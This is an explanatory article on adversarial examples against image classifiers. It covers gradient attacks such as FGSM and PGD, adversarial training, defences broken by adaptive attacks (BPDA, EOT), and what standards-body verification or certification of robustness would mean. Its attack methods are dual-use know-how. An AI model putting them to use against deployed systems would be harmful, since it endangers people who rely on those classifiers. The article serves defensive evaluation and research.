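# Defences against adversarial examples, and what it would take for a standards body to verify an AI system

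## Adversarial examples, and two meanings of "verified"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In the textbook case, an image classifier (a program that has learned from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows) labels a photograph correctly, then labels it an ostrich after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known of the effect in deep neural networks since 2013, and nobody has yet built a network free of it. It also occurs outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed-limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane.

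People who buy, regulate or ride in such systems would like someone other than the maker to verify that the systems resist adversarial examples. Mathematicians and auditors mean different things by "verify".

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f for the classifier, a function that takes an input x and returns a label. In CIFAR-10, a much-used research collection of small photographs in ten classes, x is a list of 3,072 numbers: 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is another list of 3,072 numbers. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example when

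δ ∈ Δ and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The term "perturbation set" can refer to either Δ or the set of altered images it produces. Some researchers, including Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare f(x + δ) with the true label instead. The two versions agree whenever the model classifies x correctly.

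Without Δ the definition would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Researchers mostly measure the size of a change δ in two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line length, √(Σδᵢ²). An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an ℓ2 limit also permits a larger change to a few of them. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value by up to eight steps. Researchers use these distances because they are easy to compute with, but neither measures what a person sees. Sliding a picture one pixel to the left makes no difference to a viewer but can be a very large change by either measure.

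A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to learn how the system performs against the worst-case attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send queries and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained weights.

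Checking a model against even one threat model is hard. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of a single small photograph. Nobody can try them all, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and report robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is only an upper bound, because a better attack may be found later. A robustness guarantee, a proof that covers every altered version at once, would not have this weakness.

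### The first reports, and the linear argument

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label for an image and searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that made the network output that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This worked on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel was enough, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel's range.

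Two of their other findings shaped later work. First, a network still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. So the networks tolerated random noise quite well but failed when the changes were in particular directions. Second, adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data, though the rate ranged from 2% to 87% across the pairs of digit classifiers they compared. Because of this transfer, a black-box attacker can build their own model, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the real target.

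*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, nearly the opposite of early guesses that blamed their extreme nonlinearity. For example, a linear model might compute a score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and answer "cat" when the score is positive. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, an attacker can raise the score the most by setting each δᵢ to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of its weight. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

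Now put in numbers. With 3,072 inputs, every weight of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, the score moves by

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96.

Each pixel value contributes about 0.0003 to the shift in the score, and no pixel changes visibly. Any image with a score between 0 and 0.96 can lose its "cat" label. If the attacker chose the signs at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than 0.96. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this gap between noise and attack on the digits.

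High dimension makes this worse. The limit on each pixel stays the same as images get bigger, but the number of terms in the sum grows. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with the same weights the shift is about 47. Scores on ordinary images also grow, but more slowly when the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image. In that case, an ordinary score grows like √n and the attacker's shift grows like n, so the ratio of the shift to the score grows like √n.

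For a real network the weights are no longer a single list, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced them with the gradient of the training loss J, which records how the loss responds to each pixel:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. This "fast gradient sign method" costs one gradient computation. On handwritten digits, with a generous ε of 0.25, it drove one network to an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

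*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) has since given a theoretical account of part of this. It proves that convolutional networks (the usual design for images) with random weights have adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x with d entries. For d = 3,072, that is around 2% of the length of x, up to a constant factor. A single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95. The proof covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it leaves open how much training helps or hurts.

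The linear argument is weaker for trained deep networks, because it assumes that the network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by computing exactly where a network bends along a given line, and found more bends in the fast-gradient direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above is still right for linear models, and the attack it inspired works on deep networks, but the reason it works on them is less clear than the arithmetic suggests.

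### Features people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a rival account, in which the cause lies in the data. The paper defines a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning E[y·φ(x)] is above zero. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after the worst allowed change to each input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues claim that ordinary image collections contain many features that are useful but not robustly useful. These are patterns that really do correlate with a label such as "cat", but that people don't notice and a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

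In the experiment behind this claim, the researchers took CIFAR-10 training pictures, chose a new label for each at random, perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network gave it the new label, and saved it under that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. The researchers then trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on unaltered pictures. The network got 63.3% right, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried true information about the classes. This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar pictures will pick up similar hidden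 patterns.

This account does not explain everything, as Ilyas and colleagues said in a footnote. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate attacks that exploit such features from what they call adversarial bugs, which are blind spots peculiar to one trained copy of a network. They built examples to fool one copy but not others trained from different random starting points. Mild flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts returned about 86% of these examples to their original label, whereas ordinary attack examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time after the same changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, that if the hidden patterns were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

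Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly and let the interference add up, much as the pixels did in the linear example. In small artificial models, changing the amount of overlap changed vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced overlap, and only through an indirect measure. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, uses the feature account to explain the reduction: a network trained against attacks drops its non-robust features, so it has fewer to store and packs them less tightly.

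Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, and got about 3,060 out of 3,072. Natural images of a class occupy about 20 dimensions. If the network's "cat" region extends across nearly all the dimensions of image space, every dog picture is close to an input that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions. Even the most robust networks were still badly out of line with human perception overall. A few of their class regions had dimensions approaching those of natural images, and only those regions showed signs of matching what a person sees.

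These accounts overlap more than they compete, and none is generally accepted. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that the field had no consensus on the mechanism, and Elimadi still called the question open in August 2026. Without an agreed cause, an engineer cannot declare a network safe by showing that the cause has been removed. Someone has to examine the particular network, either by attacking it or by proving something about it.

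### Two meanings of "verified"

In mathematics and computer science, to verify a system is to prove that it meets a written specification. For a neural network, the proof covers specific weights, a specific input and a defined set of allowed changes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), an international standard on applying formal methods to neural networks, gives a typical question: does the label of this image change if the value of some pixel changes? For a given network and image, the answer is either yes or no, but an attempt to find it can end in a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. According to the standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis.

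The other meaning of "verified" comes from conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the terms, and none of the definitions requires a mathematical proof. Testing is determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure, such as running an attack on 10,000 images and counting how many the model still classifies correctly. Verification is using objective evidence to confirm that a claim about past events or existing results is true. Validation is using such evidence to confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. In certification, an independent third party issues a statement that the requirements are met. If the maker issues the statement, it is called a "declaration".

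So a network can be verified in one sense and not in the other. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can recheck a proof without relying on an authority, but the proof does not cover anything outside its specification, such as whether the camera is dirty or whether the company installed the network it analysed. An assessor can check those things, but the assessor's finding depends on samples and judgement, and the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

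These definitions allow an assessor to accept a proof as the objective evidence. The obstacle is usually that the requirement is too vague to prove, as with "an appropriate level of robustness". An assessor could at least ask for a proof of a precise requirement, such as "no change of up to 8/255 per pixel alters the label on any of these images". Even then, the proof would be narrower than people used to cryptography might expect. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs.

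### Who writes the standard and who issues the certificate

The phrase "a standards body verified it" combines jobs that different organisations do. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, write international standards through technical committees of national members. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, often use the same texts. They approved ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), which sets out basic AI terms, unchanged as a European standard.

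ISO does not issue certificates. No company can be "certified by ISO", and nobody may use its logo to suggest otherwise. External certification bodies issue the certificates, and separate accreditation bodies, usually national, check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* adds that ISO does not accredit certifiers either. Accreditation is not compulsory. A certificate from an unaccredited body may be sound, but the buyer has no independent confirmation that the certifier is competent.

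NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, not a membership organisation. It publishes technical guidance, and its guidance on adversarial attacks is voluntary. By statute it also coordinates public-sector standards and conformity assessment activities in the United States, according to NIST's *Conformity assessment*. It seldom accredits assessment bodies itself. Under the rules of one NIST programme, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), it accepts requests for accreditation only when US law directs it to, when another agency asks, or when an American industry faces a mandatory foreign requirement and has no satisfactory alternative.

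## Training a model on attacked inputs

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training. Ordinary training shows the network a labelled picture and adjusts the weights so that the right label scores higher. Adversarial training first alters the picture to make the network fail, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the altered picture right. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with their fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training is still the main defence in use, and Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that every competitive model on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, relies on it. Adversarial training makes adversarial examples harder to find, but it doesn't prove that none are left.

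### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one picture x with label y, the inner maximum is the loss J under the worst change the threat model allows. E averages this loss over all pictures, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights θ to make the average as small as possible. If Δ contains only the zero change, the formula describes ordinary training.

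If anyone could solve the inner problem exactly, training would also produce proofs of robustness. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a worst-case loss below log 2 means that the right label keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no adversarial example exists for that picture. But the loss has many separate peaks inside the perturbation set, and a practical search finds a high one that may not be the highest, so a low loss after training doesn't prove that the model is robust.

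### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the step

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The part inside the brackets is a small fast-gradient step of size α. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest allowed picture. For an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.

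For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. A pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step takes it to 109, which clipping brings back to 108, and the seventh leaves it at 108. In a real network, the gradient's sign can change between steps because the network is nonlinear, and a single large step would miss that change.

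Once the search has found δ, the program holds it fixed and updates the weights on the altered picture:

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ J(θ, x + δ, y),

where η is the learning rate. It isn't obvious that this works, since changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, says that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst point does give a direction that lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues admit that its assumptions fail here: their networks have kinks, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately. Their case rests on experiments. The loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and although the end points lay far apart, the losses there were nearly equal. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better,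 while allowing that isolated higher peaks might exist.

Training on attacked inputs takes more computing time than ordinary training. Each step of the attack needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so k steps add k such passes to the one that updates the weights. An attack pass takes slightly less computation because it needs no gradients for the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one.

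Mądry and colleagues used the method to train a CIFAR-10 network that had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures ("clean accuracy") and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. The same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Network size mattered a lot, as small networks that could learn to classify unaltered pictures sometimes gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD.

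### TRADES: putting a price on robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the failures into two kinds:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of pictures that the model gets wrong with no attack at all. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind its own term. In the two-class version, f(x) is a score whose sign is the answer, y is +1 or −1, and φ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative:

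min over f of E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

The first term compares the model's answer with the label. The second compares its answer on the original picture with its answer on the attacked version x′, without using the label. A smaller λ puts more weight on consistency under attack. TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a white-box setting where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%. Bartoldson and colleagues still used it for their record model in 2024.

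### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Since the inner steps take so much computation, an obvious way to reduce it is to take only one. Mądry and colleagues tried this and found that at larger values of ε the network adapted to the narrow range of pictures the one-step attack produces, and had no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a random start before the single step can prevent this failure, as *SORA* (2026) recounts. But it doesn't always work, and the failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, has kept recurring in new forms.

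In one CIFAR-10 run reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch (one pass through the training pictures), while the network still resisted the one-step attack used in training. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights more often, and found that the drop took only 75 batches. During the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints. Over the same stretch, the direction of the one-step attack stopped resembling that of PGD (the cosine between them fell from 0.82 to zero). The one-step attack no longer worked, so the network was in effect training on clean pictures.

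Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while the network lost 69 to 77% of its robust accuracy, so minimizing the loss does not move the weights back. To prevent collapse, Pan checks robustness on held-out pictures after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if robustness drops. Half the runs of Pan's base method on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The reset fails for the simplest one-step training, where the running average drifts too.

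Two papers offer other explanations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the perturbation as a trigger that the network learns to recognise, as in a backdoor attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the problem to the loss of features that several classes share. The starting point also matters. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that one-step training from scratch collapsed at a perturbation limit of 8 pixel steps, whereas light fine-tuning of a pretrained network stayed stable at limits up to about twice that.

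A weak test did not reveal the collapse, which is worrying for anyone who has to check such a model. Pan's network scored 86% robust accuracy against a three-step PGD attack, higher than before the collapse, but the ten-step attack defeated it.

When one-step training holds up, it can give nearly the same robustness as full PGD training in much less time. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on the same small network (ResNet-18), with the same schedule and no added data. It scored them with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that RobustBench also uses. On CIFAR-10, full PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.5% and took 7,027 seconds, while the one-step method LIET scored 50.0% in 2,605 seconds. Another method, NuAT, matched them on CIFAR-10 but scored only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, where PGD with averaging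 scored 26.9%.

### Generated pictures and the climb to 75%

Adversarial training can also fail more slowly, through robust overfitting. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates, robust accuracy on test pictures peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, even though the training loss keeps falling. This happens because the network has too few pictures to learn from. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training, so researchers used generative models to make more.

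*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports 60.6% robust accuracy from training on synthetic images alone, slightly above the 59.53% of a 2019 method. Most of the gain came from diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model and left the rest of the training method almost unchanged. Robust overfitting disappeared, and the record robust accuracy for models trained without outside data rose from 66.1% to 70.7%, although people could not tell the new images from the old ones.

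Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula of the kind used for language models:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and E the loss that remains however large both become. In their version B and E also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. The fit showed that earlier record-holders had been too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous 267-million-parameter record at the same training cost. Their largest run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

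The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times what the record model needed. 25,000 H100 chips would need roughly 3,000 years to do this. This estimate extrapolates very far, and a better algorithm would change it.

To see where the ceiling came from, three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures (of 10,000) that had fooled the team's best model. By the study's criteria, 727 were invalid because the attack, while staying within the 8/255 limit, had blurred the object beyond recognition or made the picture look like something else. If people would correctly label every picture that did not fool the model, their average score on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive,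 but three labellers from the research team are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the labellers. With the invalid pictures left out, the model scored 79.49% and people about 96%.

This finding also matters for proofs, because a requirement that no change of up to 8/255 may alter the label would force a classifier to keep answering "horse" for some pictures in which people no longer see a horse.

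Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the present record in *MeanSparse* without any new training. They took networks that others had trained adversarially and froze the weights. Then, just before each activation function, they replaced any value close to its channel's average with that average. Small variations around the average carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. This change raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. No gradient passes through the flattened band, which could also hamper attacks that follow gradients, so I would trust these gains less than those that came from data.

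| Model | Pictures and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step PGD) |
| Best ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao, no added data | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 82.4% | 50.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

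All rows but the first use AutoAttack. ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger pictures, and its customary limit is half as big.

When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026, both MeanSparse records still stood and the newest entry dated from 2024. Research has continued, and Huang and colleagues, for example, improved results for several network designs by also training the classifier's internal representations to match those of a diffusion model. But on a small network with no extra data, the best methods of 2026 still score about 50%, so most of the rise to 75% came from generated data and larger networks. Pan and Yao suspect that part of this rise is illusory, because some of the hundreds of millions of generated pictures may be so close to the test pictures that they inflate the scores.

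### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an undefended model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel supplied this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The record-holding robust model trails the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. When each robust model is compared with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The designs are the same in all the ImageNet pairs, but only similar in about half of the pairs across the whole benchmark.

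Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019, using an artificial data set, that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Suppose one feature matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 others are almost pure noise, each shifted by 0.03 towards the label. Averaging the weak features gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse all those shifts, making the average nearly always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from this attacker, but it is right only 95% of the time. No amount of data removes that gap. The weak features are "useful but not robustly useful" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

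Zhang and colleagues gave a more extreme example, in which a line is divided into segments of length ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error but 100% robust error, because every point is within ε of a segment with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both measures.

These examples prove that a trade-off can exist, but not that photographs have one of a particular size. People do well on most attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that much of today's gap comes from how networks learn. More data and greater scale narrow this gap. Clean and robust accuracy both rose between 2017 and 2024. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found in experiments that more training data lowered both kinds of error in vision transformers. Bunzel found two robust models that beat their ordinary counterparts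 by about 0.4 points.

The most encouraging results come from models that link pictures and text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used attacked pictures from the pre-training stage onwards, instead of adding robustness to a finished model. The resulting system was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on clean pictures, and far more robust than systems in which only the picture component had been fine-tuned for robustness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found the best balance between accuracy and robustness in models with large-scale adversarial pre-training on pictures and text together. Even this approach loses some accuracy, and few organisations can afford to pre-train at that scale, so most buyers will still have to give up some accuracy for robustness.

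### When the attacker leaves the trained set

The min-max formula covers only changes within Δ. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a limit of ε = 0.3, and it kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack at that limit. Its accuracy held at smaller limits but dropped sharply just beyond 0.3. Some decline is inevitable, because an attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

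An attacker can also find inputs that training didn't cover by using a different distance measure. On RobustBench, the usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in ℓ2 distance and 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one colour value. An attack within the ℓ2 limit can change a single colour value by 127 of its 255 steps, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Training against attacks within one limit therefore leaves out some of the attacks within the other. RobustBench ranks networks separately for each limit, and different networks lead. Small rotations of the whole picture generally exceed both limits.

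## Testing a defence, and why many failed

Adversarial training builds resistance into a network's weights. Most other defences process the picture before the network sees it, check the answer afterwards, or combine several networks. Some need no retraining, so the owner of an existing model can add them. But their record is poor. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few defences had withstood attacks designed for them, and that other researchers had quickly shown most published ones to be incorrect.

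### Defences around the model

An input transformation alters a picture before it reaches the classifier, in the hope of removing the attacker's faint pattern while keeping the object recognisable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested several transformations, including JPEG compression, cropping and rescaling, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. Another, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

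Purification uses an image generator to redraw the picture. In DiffPure, the method of Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, the program first adds random noise z to the picture xₐ that it receives:

x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z.

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as t\*, the chosen amount of noise, grows. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean pictures closer together. But too much noise also wipes out the object, so t\* must be a compromise. The output is rarely the original picture. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers mostly smooth the attacker's changes rather than reverse them.

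A detector accepts or rejects a picture by examining either the picture itself or the values inside the network as it processes the picture. Some detectors are second networks trained on attacked and clean examples. Others apply a statistical test, or check whether adding randomness changes the classifier's answer.

An ensemble gives the same picture to several networks and chooses the label by a vote or an average of their outputs. The defence depends on the other networks resisting an attack that fools one of them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines an ensemble that combines an ordinary network with two that use only two or four bits for each weight and activation.

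Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, changes the training instead. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The trainer divides a first network's scores by a large constant, the "temperature", which spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. A second network then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. Once trained, the second network takes in unaltered pictures. It runs without the division, so it labels them with extreme confidence.

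### How a defence can hide its gradients

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If such an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the gradient did not lead the attack to one. In the second case, called gradient masking, the defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples.

In distillation, rounding alone can cause this. Suppose the right class leads a wrong one by 200 points. The wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also becomes zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. If the attacker divides both scores by 100, their order doesn't change, so every label and every adversarial example stays the same. But the lead is now 2 points, the wrong class has a probability of about 12%,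 and the gradient is usable again. Tramèr and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke distillation in 2016 by dividing the scores this way.

Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and found three ways in which it arises:

- A step such as rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, or no slope at all. The attacker can run the real step forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). JPEG compression returns nearly the picture it received, so the approximation can simply be "output equals input".
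- A random step gives a different gradient on every run. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT).
- A long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can rewrite the problem in other variables or approximate the chain.

These techniques reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of the input transformations mentioned above. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had scored 80% on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The inventors had trained the network against an attack that their encoding weakened, so the network never saw strong adversarial examples.

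### The record

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, from seven papers, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Their attacker either did not know about the detector, knew its design but not its parameters, or knew everything about it. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed even against the attacker who did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. For example, a detector that read the network's internal values had caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of clean pictures.

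The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors by searching for a picture that the classifier would get wrong and the detector would accept. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. One of the detectors that failed was responding to changes in the border around the digits, where pixels are nearly always zero until an ordinary attack disturbs them. It found nothing on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

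The most resistant detector looked for disagreement between randomised copies of the network. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on it failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They rewrote the attack's objective and succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector partly worked.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers claiming white-box robustness without a proof that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six completely and one partially under each paper's own threat model. Their attacks did not reduce the robustness of the other two, both forms of adversarial training, below what the papers claimed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial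 training among the defences that withstand adaptive evaluation, although it reduces accuracy.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included one, but Tramèr and colleagues still brought thirteen defences below their claimed robustness. They had chosen the defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. The sample was not random, so their results don't establish a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the teams behind twelve of them confirmed the results.

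Often the original attack had stopped too early. One paper reported that an ensemble trained to be diverse had 48.4% accuracy against ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size reduced the same networks' accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, and with 250 it was 10%. Three restarts for each picture reduced it to 7%, and repeated runs of a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

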